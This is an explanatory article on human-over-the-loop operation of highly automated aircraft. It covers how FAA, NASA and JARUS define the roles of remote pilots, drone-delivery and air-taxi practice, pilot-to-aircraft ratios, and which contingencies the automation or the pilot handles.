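# Human-over-the-loop operation: one remote pilot handling contingencies for several highly automated aircraft

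## Remote pilots, automated aircraft and the reasons for supervising several at once

In human-over-the-loop operation, each uncrewed aircraft flies itself, and a remote pilot on the ground acts only when the automation reports a problem it cannot resolve. A normal flight takes little or none of the pilot's time, so one person can look after several aircraft at once. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, distinguishes this arrangement from two others, in which the human either controls the automation directly or actively monitors it. Small delivery drones already fly in parts of the United States with one remote pilot responsible for several aircraft. For larger aircraft, including air taxis with no pilot on board, the arrangement so far exists only in plans and simulators.

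### The equipment and the people around a flight

The pilot of an ordinary light aircraft holds it steady, steers it along a route, looks out for other traffic and lands it. A highly automated aircraft does all four itself. Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2022), a plan for air taxis that involved its joint venture Wisk, sorts such tasks by how much a person can intervene. Nobody on the ground can intervene in the controls that keep the aircraft stable. The aircraft follows its route as a fixed sequence of steps, which the remote pilot can interrupt. In an emergency it chooses from a finite set of prepared responses, such as flying to the best landing site it can reach on its remaining battery charge, and the remote pilot may overrule the choice.

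The remote pilot's station resembles a dispatcher's desk more than a cockpit. In Boeing's design, it shows each aircraft's progress against its plan, technical health and remaining energy, along with the wind. The pilot directs an aircraft mainly by sending it a revised flight plan. When an air traffic controller wants an immediate turn or climb, the pilot can also enter heading and altitude commands, much as an airline pilot does with an autopilot.

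The remote pilot's commands and the aircraft's status reports travel over a data connection called the command-and-control (C2) link. When the link fails (a "lost link"), the aircraft follows procedures loaded beforehand, and the remote pilot can no longer override it. The aircraft must therefore at least be able to finish a flight safely without any help.

Pilots on board avoid collisions by looking out of the window and moving away from traffic, a practice called "see and avoid", as a Wing representative explained to The Robot Report. Detect and avoid (DAA) equipment and procedures replace the onboard pilot's eyesight. Wing, the drone-delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses ADS-B, a radio signal that many aircraft send to broadcast their position. Wing announced FAA approval of its method in December 2023. Its rival Zipline adds small microphones that detect aircraft up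 to two miles away in any direction, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. The microphones are useful because some aircraft broadcast nothing.

Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart in busy airspace by giving each one clearances and instructions, still mostly by voice radio. Delivery drones mostly fly without it. The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* explains that flights below 400 feet and beyond the pilot's sight get no direct air traffic services. The agency supplies current airspace restrictions, and operators are responsible for flying safely within them. Operators increasingly do this by exchanging flight data automatically. By June 2026, this exchange covered nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month between Flytrex, which delivers around Dallas, and other operators, according to the company's press release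 *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026).

### A delivery flight

According to the FAA's *Written Re-evaluation of the 2024 Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2025), a typical US drone delivery covers 3 to 10 miles and takes 5 to 20 minutes each way, cruising at 150 to 375 feet. Very little of the flight involves the remote pilot. Blanks's *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* describes the pilot's work from the company's perspective.

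When an order comes in, Wing's software plans the route and runs the health checks. The remote pilot does nothing for this flight, but sits in an office, perhaps several states away, watching the weather, other air traffic and the state of the whole system across a service area.

The drone takes off by itself, but it may suddenly need its remote pilot at this point. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a profile in MIT Technology Review, reports that a Flytrex remote pilot stepped in when the wind picked up seconds after a take-off and got the drone back safely.

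En route, the drone follows its path while the remote pilot monitors traffic and alerts without a live camera picture or a joystick. Avoiding other aircraft can still be the pilot's job. In trials with Wing that Julie Adams of Oregon State University presented in 2025, remote pilots did this manually, according to the *Meeting Summary* (2025) of the m:N Working Group, a forum of government, industry and university specialists.

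At the customer's address, a Wing drone stays in the air and lowers the parcel on a tether. Zipline's newer drone lowers a small carrier from 300 feet, and Amazon's drops the box from 13 feet (DroneXL, *Drone Delivery Tracker*, 2026). Wing's remote pilot has no task during the delivery unless an alert appears. The Wing drone then returns and lands on its charging pad. If it needs repositioning, a ground worker based in the area moves it.

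### A planned air-taxi flight

Boeing's air taxi would carry four to six passengers over 30 to 60 nautical miles, cruising between 1,200 and 5,000 feet, often in airspace where controllers separate the traffic. The remote pilot, termed a "multi-vehicle supervisor" in the plan, is the legal pilot in command of up to three aircraft at a time. The table follows one flight between two vertiports, the landing sites built for such aircraft.

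| Stage | Aircraft, ground staff and controllers | Remote pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A fleet manager prepares a timed route with energy reserves and alternative landing sites, and agrees it with air traffic control and the vertiports | Reviews the plan, accepts legal responsibility for the flight and uploads the plan to the aircraft |
| Boarding and tow-out | Ground staff check the aircraft, load it and tow it to the pad | Arranges the tow with the vertiport and ground staff |
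| Take-off | Controllers clear the whole route; the aircraft takes off automatically within its time slot | Verifies that the outside services along the route are available, then sends the signal that permits take-off |
| Cruise | The aircraft flies the route, tracks its energy and avoids hazards | Watches traffic and wind, requests changes, follows any instruction from controllers |
| Approach | The vertiport manager checks that the aircraft can safely approach | Confirms the landing slot; if permission is missing, chooses between holding, a later approach and another vertiport |
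| Landing | The aircraft lands, detects touchdown and turns off its motors | Makes a last system check, starts the landing, then verifies the shutdown |
| After the flight | Ground staff unload and recharge the aircraft | Helps complete the flight report and drops the C2 link, which ends the responsibility |

Boeing's remote pilot is much busier than Wing's. Wing's pilot has no routine action to perform for each flight, while Boeing's has at least half a dozen even when nothing goes wrong. This routine work grows with every aircraft added, however reliable the aircraft are.

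Radio calls could add much more to the pilot's workload. The NASA study *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, by Saephan and Sadler, lists seven calls that one simulated air taxi needs between San Jose and San Francisco: a request to depart, requests to cross two controlled zones, a report on leaving each of three zones, and a request to land. Four such flights would need 28 calls. Boeing plans to avoid nearly all of these calls by settling the full route before departure and automating the transfer from one controller to the next. But Saephan and Sadler note that the FAA expects the first remotely piloted air taxis to use ordinary voice radio. NASA's *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* describes routine voice contact with controllers as a potential barrier to having one pilot supervise several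 aircraft.

### Why operators want one pilot for several aircraft

These operations are described by the ratio of pilots to aircraft. In a 1:N operation, one remote pilot supervises N aircraft, while in an m:N operation, a team of m remote pilots shares N aircraft, so a busy pilot can hand over an aircraft to a colleague. An airliner with two pilots on its flight deck is 2:1.

Labour cost is the plainest reason to raise N. Practical Ecommerce gave better economics as the benefit when UPS's drone subsidiary planned for three aircraft per operator. Wing's job advertisement *sUAS Flight Operator (FTC)*, which closed in February 2026, offered $115,000 a year for a post in Dallas. Over about 2,000 working hours, that is $57.50 an hour, so a 20-minute round trip with its own pilot would cost about $19 in wages. The figure falls to about $6.40 with three drones per pilot, $1.90 with ten and just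 under a dollar with twenty. This rough estimate favours high ratios because it assumes that the pilot always has a full set of drones in the air. Even so, going from one aircraft to three removes two-thirds of the wage cost, while going from ten to twenty removes only another twentieth of the original amount, so wages alone are a weak argument for going far beyond ten.

Volume is a stronger reason for having each pilot supervise several aircraft. In Zipline's *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones*, Jeff Williams, who runs the company's US operations, argues that drone delivery differs from the rest of aviation because far more aircraft make much shorter trips. Zipline wants FAA approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson, according to Walsh (2026) in *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*. If each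 delivery took 20 minutes and the service ran 14 hours a day, about 3,100 drones would be in the air at any moment. With one pilot per drone, the two metropolitan areas would need about 3,100 pilots on duty at once, compared with 310 if each pilot supervised ten drones. Uber is aiming for a million drone trips a day by 2029, according to Daleo (2026) in *Uber's Drone Delivery Bet*. Zipline's figure is a ceiling and Uber's is a goal, and customers may not order that much.

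Finding so many pilots would be hard because the job requires training. According to Newsroom America, Flytrex requires an FAA drone certificate and a course lasting weeks. The remote pilot in the profile was training to be a commercial pilot and flight instructor when he applied, and people with that background have other careers open to them.

The economics are different for air taxis, because a pilot on board a small aircraft adds weight and may take a seat that a passenger could pay for. Boeing counts on remote supervision to remove both the weight and the cost of a flight crew. Moving the pilot to the ground removes the weight, but it saves on salary only if that pilot supervises more than one aircraft.

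### The practice in December 2026

Wing's first air carrier certificate, in 2019, allowed one named operator to fly one drone at a time. UPS obtained a broader certificate that year but still needed a separate operator for every drone in the air, according to *UAS Drone Delivery Gets Off the Ground*. The number of drones per pilot has since risen in steps. In Christiansburg, Virginia, Wing was flying two drones per pilot when it sought permission for eight at times of high demand. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* assessed the environmental effects of that change.

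Eight aircraft per pilot was an early step at one Wing site, and the company's present ratio is harder to establish. Blanks writes of "multiple simultaneous flights across entire service areas" but gives no number. Zipline argues publicly for supervising several aircraft at once, but its current ratio is also unclear. One Flytrex remote pilot described supervising up to ten aircraft at his busiest moments, though the FAA's limit for the company may be higher.

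A delivery company needs an air carrier certificate under Part 135 of the FAA's rules and an exemption or waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight. It also needs approval for one pilot to supervise several drones. At Christiansburg, Wing's operating specifications included the ratio of drones to pilots, and a separate FAA *Certificate of Waiver* exempts Wing from the rule against one person operating more than one small drone at a time. FLYING Magazine's *Walmart Drone Delivery Partner Becomes Part 135 Air Carrier* put the number of US drone companies with the air carrier certificate at six, but the certificate alone does not set how many drones a pilot may supervise. Saephan and Sadler counted five operators with approval for multi-aircraft delivery, in limited areas, as of November 2024, though that number may have changed. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part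 108 Rule* that Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

Drone delivery is no longer experimental. In November 2026 DroneXL listed Amazon as operating in 13 US metropolitan areas, Wing in six and Zipline in four places. Wing reports more than a million deliveries worldwide since 2019, and Zipline more than 2.5 million since 2016, including those by its older fleet in Africa. These totals are better evidence about the aircraft than about one pilot supervising several at once, because they include years when Wing's US certificate allowed only one flight at a time.

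Nothing comparable exists for air taxis. Saephan and Sadler drew on a simulator experiment in which each participant managed four or twelve air taxis, and Boeing plans three aircraft per pilot for the end of the decade. NASA's March 2025 white paper calls for more research and testing before recommending any way of fitting multi-aircraft operations into airspace shared with other traffic.

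## What "over the loop" means, and how it differs from in and on the loop

The remote pilots at Wing and Flytrex, and those in Boeing's air-taxi plan, all look after aircraft that fly themselves, but their jobs may be quite different. One pilot may have to spot trouble unaided, while another can wait for an alert and deal with another aircraft in the meantime. The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop" describe this difference.

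The loop is a control loop, a repeated cycle of measuring what the aircraft is doing, comparing that with what it should be doing, and correcting the difference. "In," "on" and "over" describe the human's relationship to that cycle.

### The FAA's three categories

The FAA defines the categories in section 3 of its *Urban Air Mobility Concept of Operations* (version 2.0, April 2023), which describes how air taxis might come to fly routinely over cities.

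A human in the loop ("human-within-the-loop", or HWTL, in the FAA's terminology) is always in direct control of the automation. The human need not control the rotors or rudder directly, so a pilot whose stick movements pass through a stabilising computer is still in the loop.

A human on the loop (HOTL) actively monitors the automation as it flies the aircraft and can take full control at any time, whether out of necessity or preference.

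A human over the loop (HOVTL) monitors passively, and the automation tells them whether to act and what to do. The FAA says the automation calls on the human either for an exception it cannot reconcile or for escalation under a set of rules.

Suppose an air taxi's destination closes, and flying to any alternative landing site would use some of the battery charge that the operator holds in reserve. The software can't find a solution that satisfies all its constraints, so it passes the problem to the remote pilot as an exception. Rules can also require escalation when the software has found a good solution. For example, an operator might require a person to approve every landing away from the planned site. Exceptions should become rarer as the software improves, but the frequency of rule-based calls depends on what the people who write the rules choose to require.

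The FAA's document is a concept, not a policy, and its categories help describe stages through which air-taxi operations might evolve. Meeting its definition of over the loop is not required for flight and does not give an operator permission to fly.

### NASA's version

NASA researchers use the same three names but sort them by the kind of command the human gives. In Shish's *eVTOL Aircraft and Automation*, a human within the loop gives control commands, moving the aircraft directly with hand controls. A human on the loop gives tactical commands, such as a new heading or altitude, through an autopilot and flight-management system. A human over the loop gives strategic commands, about where the flight should go and what it should accomplish, through a mission-management system.

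A NASA simulator study shows how much automation a designer can add without moving the pilot over the loop. In *An Examination of Powered-Lift Aircraft Operations in Urban Areas*, Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues gave pilots three levels of help in bringing an air taxi to a hover before landing. With the least help, the aircraft held its height and direction and stopped when the pilot let go of the controls, but gusts made it drift. With more help, it slowed down automatically and displayed where it would stop, but the prediction moved with the wind and the pilot had to correct it. With the most help, the pilot picked a point over the ground, and the aircraft adjusted its braking to arrive there. The pilot was now choosing a target instead of steering, but was still watching the approach and could move the target at any moment.

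The FAA's and NASA's definitions usually agree, but they can classify the same pilot differently. Boeing's remote pilot sends revised flight plans, which are strategic commands, so NASA's scheme places the pilot over the loop. If the pilot found the reason for a change by actively watching the traffic and the wind, the FAA's definition places the pilot on the loop. NASA's definition describes what the pilot can tell the aircraft to do, while the FAA's also covers what prompts the pilot to do it. The prompt is more informative for deciding how many aircraft one person can look after, because sending a flight plan takes a moment, while watching for reasons to change it can take the whole flight.

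### Older scales and the JARUS levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ways of dividing work between people and computers on a ten-step scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. At step 1 the human does the whole job. At step 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At step 6 it gives the human time to stop the action, but doesn't need approval. At step 9 it does the job and informs the human only if its programming calls for that, and at step 10 it needs no human.

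Over-the-loop operation can move between steps on this scale during a flight. An uneventful flight is near step 9. When the automation contacts the remote pilot with a proposed diversion, the flight moves to about step 5, then returns to near step 9 once the pilot has answered.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens made the scale more flexible in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and let each have its own degree of automation. A weather service, for example, might gather and analyse all its data automatically and leave the choice of action entirely to a person.

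Aviation now has several competing schemes. The FAA's safety framework for aircraft automation refers readers to work by five other bodies, including the European Union's aviation regulator and the organisation that defined the levels of driving automation for cars. The scheme closest to over-the-loop operation comes from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of experts from national aviation regulators. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) assesses the roles of the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulator at each level of automation.

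The levels run from 0 to 5, and EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* illustrates them with the example of controlling a drone's speed. At level 0, the pilot works the throttle with no airspeed measurement. At level 1, the drone displays its airspeed and the limits, and at level 2, the pilot selects an airspeed and the machine adjusts the throttle to match. At level 3, "supervised automation", the machine selects the airspeed under the pilot's supervision. At level 4, "manage by exception", it selects the airspeed and alerts the pilot if the drone breaches a preset limit. At level 5, nobody expects the pilot to monitor the speed or intervene.

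Level 3 corresponds well to on the loop, because the human must monitor continuously. Level 4 resembles over the loop, because the human need not monitor continuously but must be available and able to intervene. The match is imperfect because a level 4 alert may indicate only that something is wrong, while under the FAA's definition the automation gives the human instructions for dealing with it.

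JARUS also assigns its levels to individual functions rather than to a whole aircraft. In EU Drone Port's example of a drone that follows a person, sensing the person, controlling the flight and responding to obstacles can each be at a different level. Each level applies only within stated operating conditions, so a function that needs no supervision in light wind may need it in a gale. The FAA's categories are also much easier to apply one function at a time.

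### Four questions

The FAA's definition covers four questions: who watches the flight, who notices that something is wrong, who decides that a human is needed, and who proposes what to do.

| Question | In the loop | On the loop | Over the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches? | The pilot, while controlling the flight | The pilot, actively and throughout | The automation; the pilot may look, but safety does not rest on it |
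| Who notices a problem? | The pilot, helped by warnings | The pilot or the automation; the pilot must catch what the automation misses | The automation |
| Who decides that a human is needed? | Nobody has to, because the pilot is already acting | The pilot, at any time; the automation may also call | The automation, under conditions that people set in advance |
| Who proposes the action? | The pilot | Usually the pilot | The automation |

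The FAA answers three of the questions fairly directly for a human over the loop. The answer about noticing problems is a safe inference, because if the pilot is only monitoring passively, nobody else is left to find them.

Although monitoring normally means looking for something, "passive monitoring" is most sensibly read as meaning that the remote pilot has displays and may look at them, but nobody relies on the pilot doing so. A practical test is whether the operator's argument for the safety of the flight would still hold if the pilot ignored an aircraft completely until an alert sounded. If it would, the pilot is over the loop; otherwise, the pilot is on the loop.

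The definition requires the automation to tell the remote pilot what to do, but one of the FAA's two triggers is a problem that the automation cannot resolve. Rule-based escalation fits the definition, because the software has already selected an action and needs only permission. For a true exception, the most the software can do is narrow the problem to a choice, such as landing at the near site in a strong crosswind or at the far one with less battery charge in reserve. A strict reading would exclude such cases, yet they are much of the reason for having a pilot, since software that can identify the right action could often take it without one. It is better to count an alert as over the loop if it identifies the decision and the available options, which a bare warning light does not.

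### Where the pilot sits, and how many aircraft there are

None of the four questions concerns the pilot's location. The FAA's concept treats the location of the pilot in command separately from the level of automation. NASA's *Urban Air Mobility (UAM) Vision Concept of Operations (ConOps)* describes automation that is "largely human-over-the-loop" while allowing the crew to be on the aircraft or elsewhere. A pilot on board who could safely stop monitoring the flight until an alert sounded would be over the loop, while a hobbyist steering a drone by remote control is in the loop.

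NASA also applies the phrase to air traffic management, where the person over the loop doesn't have to be a pilot. A JARUS white paper similarly lists "management by exception" among the characteristics of future airspace.

The definition also doesn't specify the number of aircraft, although people often write as if it did. A list of air-taxi requirements in eVTOL News includes "Human over-the-loop M:N supervision" as a single item. NASA treats over-the-loop and m:N operations separately. In its vision document, it expects mostly over-the-loop automation at a stage with hundreds of simultaneous flights, and remote teams sharing fleets only at the next stage, with thousands. Shish's slides also list m:N operations and over-the-loop operation under separate headings.

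Over-the-loop operation frees the attention a pilot needs to handle more aircraft at once. But a pilot can be over the loop with a single aircraft, and a pilot who looks back and forth between two drones for the whole flight is on the loop with both.

The number of drones per pilot does not show how closely the pilot must watch them, as Flytrex's history illustrates. In 2019 the company flew one drone per pilot. Its chief executive, Yariv Bash, told the Wall Street Journal that one person would eventually handle a dozen drones, and that for at least a decade a human would have to pay attention throughout every flight (Mims, 2019). Bash argued that software could prepare for 99.9% of situations, but that the rest formed a long tail of very strange ones. By October 2026 a Flytrex remote pilot described handling up to ten drones at once. That is close to Bash's dozen, but it does not establish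 whether pilots still had to pay constant attention.

### Hard cases

An airline crew flying on autopilot is on the loop. The autopilot holds the altitude and follows the route, and many faults set off a warning, but the crew may not just wait for one. If somebody has entered the wrong altitude, a working autopilot will fly to it and give no warning, so the crew has to notice the error.

Even so, one system in the same cockpit works much as the FAA's over-the-loop definition describes. Airliners carry collision-avoidance equipment that tracks the radio signals of nearby aircraft, detects when one is dangerously close, and alerts the crew to climb or descend. The pilots remain on the loop because they still have to keep a lookout and supervise the rest of the flight.

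A delivery pilot is on the loop for traffic if they have to find approaching aircraft on a display and move the drones away, as in Oregon State University's trials with Wing. This is true even if the drones complete their deliveries without the pilot's help. Because the pilot has to watch the display all shift and can't attend to anything else, the job as a whole is also on the loop, and automating the parcel drop further would not change that.

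The answer may depend on which traffic the pilot is looking for. Flytrex and another company were the first commercial drone operators in the United States to share airspace through an automated traffic service, according to a company release in sUAS News. If such a service keeps participating drones apart, the pilot doesn't need to look for conflicts between them. DAA equipment or a person still has to detect aircraft that don't take part, such as a helicopter outside the service.

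The Flytrex pilot who brought a drone back when the wind picked up is harder to classify. Newsroom America's summary of the October 2026 MIT Technology Review profile describes the pilot as a safety net who monitors deliveries using data from GPS, lasers and other sensors. It gives the wind as the reason for the intervention but doesn't explain how the pilot learned that it had picked up.

If the system measured the gust and prompted the pilot for a decision, this was over-the-loop operation working as intended, but if the pilot saw the drone struggling and stepped in unprompted, it was on-the-loop operation. The wind rose seconds after take-off, and a pilot looking after as many as ten drones would be unlikely to notice by chance, so either an alert drew the pilot's attention or the pilot was deliberately watching take-offs. On-the-loop operation is slightly more likely, because the job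 is described as monitoring and weather is the most common hazard.

The definition allows a pilot over the loop to look at a display, see something worrying and act, so a rescue alone doesn't show that the operation depended on active monitoring. If the drone's own wind protection would have brought it home a few seconds later, the pilot only acted sooner than the automation, but if the drone would have crashed, the operation depended on active monitoring at that moment, whatever its designers had planned.

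A pilot who must approve every diversion is over the loop, although the need for approval can make the pilot seem to be in it. This arrangement is the FAA's rule-based escalation. The automation detects that the landing site has closed, selects another and alerts the pilot, who may have paid the aircraft no attention until then. All four answers match over-the-loop operation. A high rate of diversions would make the pilot busy, but it would not change the category.

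However, the aircraft must have a safe course to follow while it waits for the pilot, and a default if no answer comes, whether because the C2 link has failed or because the pilot is occupied with another aircraft. If waiting is dangerous, the pilot has to follow the flight closely enough to answer at once, which restores the active monitoring the arrangement was supposed to remove.

In Boeing and Wisk's plan for an air taxi, the person on the ground would be on the loop more often than the degree of automation suggests. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the companies avoid calling this person a "remote pilot" because, they argue, software does the piloting. Yet the plan makes this person "responsible for monitoring assigned aircraft" and able to override the automation. Someone over the loop can also have the power to override, so the duty to monitor, which in cruise includes watching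 the traffic and the wind, is better evidence that the person is on the loop. When the aircraft selects an emergency landing site and the person merely has the chance to overrule it, the arrangement is much closer to over the loop, so the same person would move between categories during a single flight.

### Intentions and behaviour

A sceptic could accept all these classifications and still doubt that they describe how remote pilots actually work. A pilot told to wait for alerts may watch every flight anyway, out of conscientiousness, boredom or distrust of the software, and one told to watch constantly may end up waiting for alarms. On this view, "over the loop" describes only what designers intend, and pilots in two control rooms with that label could work very differently.

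In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that Uber relied on the operator in the driving seat to watch the road and intervene, and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The operator had been looking at a phone. Uber had designed an on-the-loop job, but the operator was behaving like someone over the loop, who relies on the automation to call for help.

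The sceptic is right about the gap between design and behaviour, but the Tempe crash also shows that the categories are useful because they allocate duties. The design made the operator responsible for watching, so investigators could identify both the operator's lapse and the missing alert that made it so dangerous. RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* similarly says that autonomy levels in general create expectations on which technical validation, licensing and legal liability depend. Such expectations are useful even when people fail to meet them, provided that somebody checks whether they do.

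A fairly simple way for an operator to begin checking is to record whether an alert came before each intervention by a remote pilot. An unprompted intervention that prevented an accident is a case that the automation missed. An operator with a steady number of these is running an on-the-loop service, even if its documents call it something else, and should not give its pilots more aircraft on the assumption that they need not watch. The Flytrex wind incident would belong in this record, but it can't be classified without the missing detail about the alert.

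If the record shows that pilots never stepped in without an alert, it is harder to interpret. The automation may have caught every problem, or the pilots may have stopped watching and missed the same problems it did. To find out which, the operator has to search recordings of flights that seemed uneventful for close calls that led to neither an alert nor an intervention. The operator can also rehearse failures in a simulator with pilots who are busy with other tasks, because pilots who keep watching out of habit would make the automation look better than it is.

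Prinzel et al. (2021) included how people will divide the work with such systems among NASA's research priorities for managing contingencies, and the question was still open at that time. The sceptic's complaint is therefore fair against an operator that has only the label. "Over the loop" becomes a factual claim once the operator states which functions it covers and in what conditions, and shows that flights stay safe when nobody is watching them.

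## Which contingencies the automation must handle alone and which it can pass to the pilot

A contingency is any event that stops a flight from going as planned, such as a failing motor, a thunderstorm or a closed landing site. Designers have to decide in advance which contingencies the automation must handle alone and which it can pass to the remote pilot. The choice depends on how long the aircraft can wait for a decision and how much human judgement the decision needs.

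### The time test

An alert may have to wait while the pilot finishes with another aircraft. The pilot then has to notice it, understand the situation and decide what to do, and the command has to travel back over the C2 link. The automation can pass a contingency on only if:

time available > waiting + noticing + understanding + deciding + transmitting

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a free pilot takes 5 seconds to notice an alert, 20 to understand it and 10 to decide, and that sending the command takes another 5, for a total of 40 seconds. If a collision is 25 seconds away, the aircraft has to avoid it alone because the pilot would respond too late. The aircraft can pass a diversion to the pilot if it has six minutes of reserve before it must commit to a landing site. If the pilot is first busy with another aircraft for 90 seconds, the total rises to 130 seconds, which still leaves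 enough time for the diversion.

Waiting for the pilot's attention is the part of the response time that grows when a pilot looks after more aircraft. Suppose that better displays and ready-made instructions cut understanding and deciding to 5 seconds each. A free pilot would then need 20 seconds to respond, which leaves 5 seconds to spare before the collision. If the pilot was busy with another aircraft for longer than that, the response would again come too late. A task that is safe to leave to a pilot with one aircraft may therefore be unsafe when that pilot has several.

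The time available ends at the last moment when a command would still work, which may be well before the danger arrives. If the six minutes of reserve must also cover a four-minute flight to the other landing site, the pilot has only two minutes to answer, and the 130-second response comes ten seconds too late. Designers should also use slow response times in the calculation, because a pilot who averages 40 seconds will often take longer.

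A pilot who has enough time to respond may still be unable to help. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, warns against relying on a pilot who lacks the situation awareness to respond (a grasp of what is happening and what comes next) or whose skills have faded. There may also be faults that no pilot can fix. For example, the paper says it is unclear what a pilot could do to recover an eight-rotor aircraft if the system controlling its rotors fails catastrophically.

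### Seven kinds of contingency

The table applies both criteria to seven common contingencies. The times are rough, and a particular aircraft or route could change them.

| Contingency | Time available | Judgement needed | What the aircraft does first | What may be left to the remote pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic conflict | Seconds | Little | Moves clear, then returns to its route | A new route if the traffic persists |
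| Power or propulsion fault | Under a second to stay stable; minutes to land | Little at first, more when choosing a site | Steadies itself and heads for a site within reach | Choosing another reachable site; calling emergency services |
| Loss of satellite navigation | Seconds to minutes | Some | Switches to its other sensors | Whether to continue, divert or land |
| Lost link | No command can arrive | Little on board, more on the ground | Follows the procedure loaded beforehand | Warning controllers and the landing site |
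| Weather | Seconds for a gust, up to an hour for a storm | Considerable for a storm | Corrects for the gust; stays out of the storm | Whether to wait, go around or turn back |
| Closed landing site | Usually minutes | Moderate | Slows down, holds or breaks off the approach | Whether to wait or divert |
| Ill passenger | Minutes | A great deal | Continues on its route | Whether to land early, and where |

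Most contingencies include some actions that must happen immediately and others that can wait, so designers do better to divide each contingency between the automation and the pilot than to assign all of it to one of them. When a motor fails, the aircraft must rebalance its remaining rotors faster than anyone on the ground could respond. There may be a minute or more to choose between two landing sites, and the pilot may know that a football match is being played at one of them.

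Loss of satellite navigation is harder to classify because its causes differ. ASSURE's *Identify Models for Advanced Air Mobility (AAM)/Urban Air Mobility (UAM) Safe Automation* (2025), a university report that the FAA sponsored but has not adopted as policy, lists jamming, spoofing (broadcasting false signals) and signal failure. It also distinguishes losses that affect one aircraft from those across a whole area. A pilot may have time to help one aircraft, but an area-wide loss could produce an alert from every aircraft at once.

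An ill passenger needs the most human judgement. The aircraft can keep flying while somebody finds out how ill the passenger is and where an ambulance could meet the flight. Boeing lists "remote passenger hospitality" as a separate function in its operations centre, so a colleague could talk to the passenger while the remote pilot arranges the landing. A medical emergency can also disrupt other flights. *High Density Vertiplex*, by McSwain, Schaefer and colleagues, describes a NASA flight test with one scenario in which an emergency aircraft arriving for a medical pickup closed a vertiport to everyone else.

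### A safe default for every exception

An aircraft that passes a decision to the pilot needs a safe default action in case the pilot doesn't answer. It also needs a deadline for starting that action, because holding in place uses battery charge. In the example where the pilot had two minutes to answer, the aircraft should set off for the other landing site by itself if the two minutes run out without an answer.

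The aircraft would need these defaults even if pilots always answered, because the C2 link can fail during any other contingency. In her slides, NASA's Irene Gregory (2025) states the underlying requirement very broadly: an aircraft that is physically able to keep flying must do so and end its mission gracefully.

ASSURE sets out what an air taxi would need if the FAA required it to continue to its destination after losing its link. Before departure, the aircraft needs its complete timed route, including the approach and the landing pad, and it must also receive every later change. Its software must detect when the link has been down for a set period and take over. It must then avoid traffic, return to its route after each avoidance manoeuvre, check that it has enough charge left and land precisely. If the charge is too low, it might divert to an emergency landing site chosen before the flight.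 A short wait at a planned point could give other aircraft time to clear the area.

The remote pilot still has work to do during a lost link. ASSURE calls for the pilot to inform the vertiport and, where appropriate, air traffic control. Somebody must then declare an emergency and alert nearby aircraft, and the vertiport will probably have to stop arrivals and departures. Losing the link to one aircraft can therefore take up a good deal of the time the pilot has for the others.

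Calling the pilot can help even if the aircraft can always finish alone. The automation's default only has to be safe, so it can still strand passengers in the wrong town or close a busy vertiport, and a pilot can often find a better option. People also cope with events that nobody planned for. Neogi and colleagues cite figures on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. These figures support keeping a capable person available, but they provide little evidence of how well someone would do after being called in from another task.

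If the default is much more dangerous than the pilot's likely answer, the operator should treat every unanswered call as a serious hazard.

A NASA simulation shows how easily designers can leave out a default. *High Density Vertiplex* (Petty, Unverricht and colleagues, 2024) tested a system in which vertiport software could automatically refuse a landing. The remote pilot, whom NASA calls the "ground control station operator", then needed a fleet manager to find a solution. If the fleet manager missed the refusal, the pilot had no way to resolve it. Each pilot had only one aircraft, so the problem came from the division of roles rather than from the pilot's workload.

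### Avoiding traffic and finding a place to land

NASA put two programs for urgent contingencies on the drones in these tests. ICAROUS detects and avoids other traffic, and Safe2Ditch manages emergency landings.

Detect-and-avoid software starts with the position and velocity of each nearby aircraft, which come from radio broadcasts, radar or other sensors. It projects the paths forward and calculates when the two aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be. If both fly straight at constant speed, the time to the closest point is

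t = −(r · v) / |v|²

where r is the other aircraft's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity. For an aircraft 1,500 metres straight ahead and closing at 60 metres per second, t is 25 seconds, as in the collision example above. If the predicted gap is too small, the software looks for a turn, climb, descent or change of speed that makes it large enough. Once the traffic has passed, the aircraft has to work out a way back to its route.

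The software ignores conflicts beyond a chosen "lookahead" time. In NASA's simulation, ICAROUS used a 20-second lookahead, which Petty and colleagues judged too long because remote pilots saw conflict warnings without knowing why. At 14 knots, a speed NASA used in its later flight test, a drone covers about 144 metres in 20 seconds. Many aircraft come that close around a busy vertiport, and some would turn away before meeting. A shorter lookahead should produce fewer puzzling warnings, but even 20 seconds is only half the 40 seconds the illustrative pilot needs, so the aircraft has to avoid traffic around a vertiport by itself.

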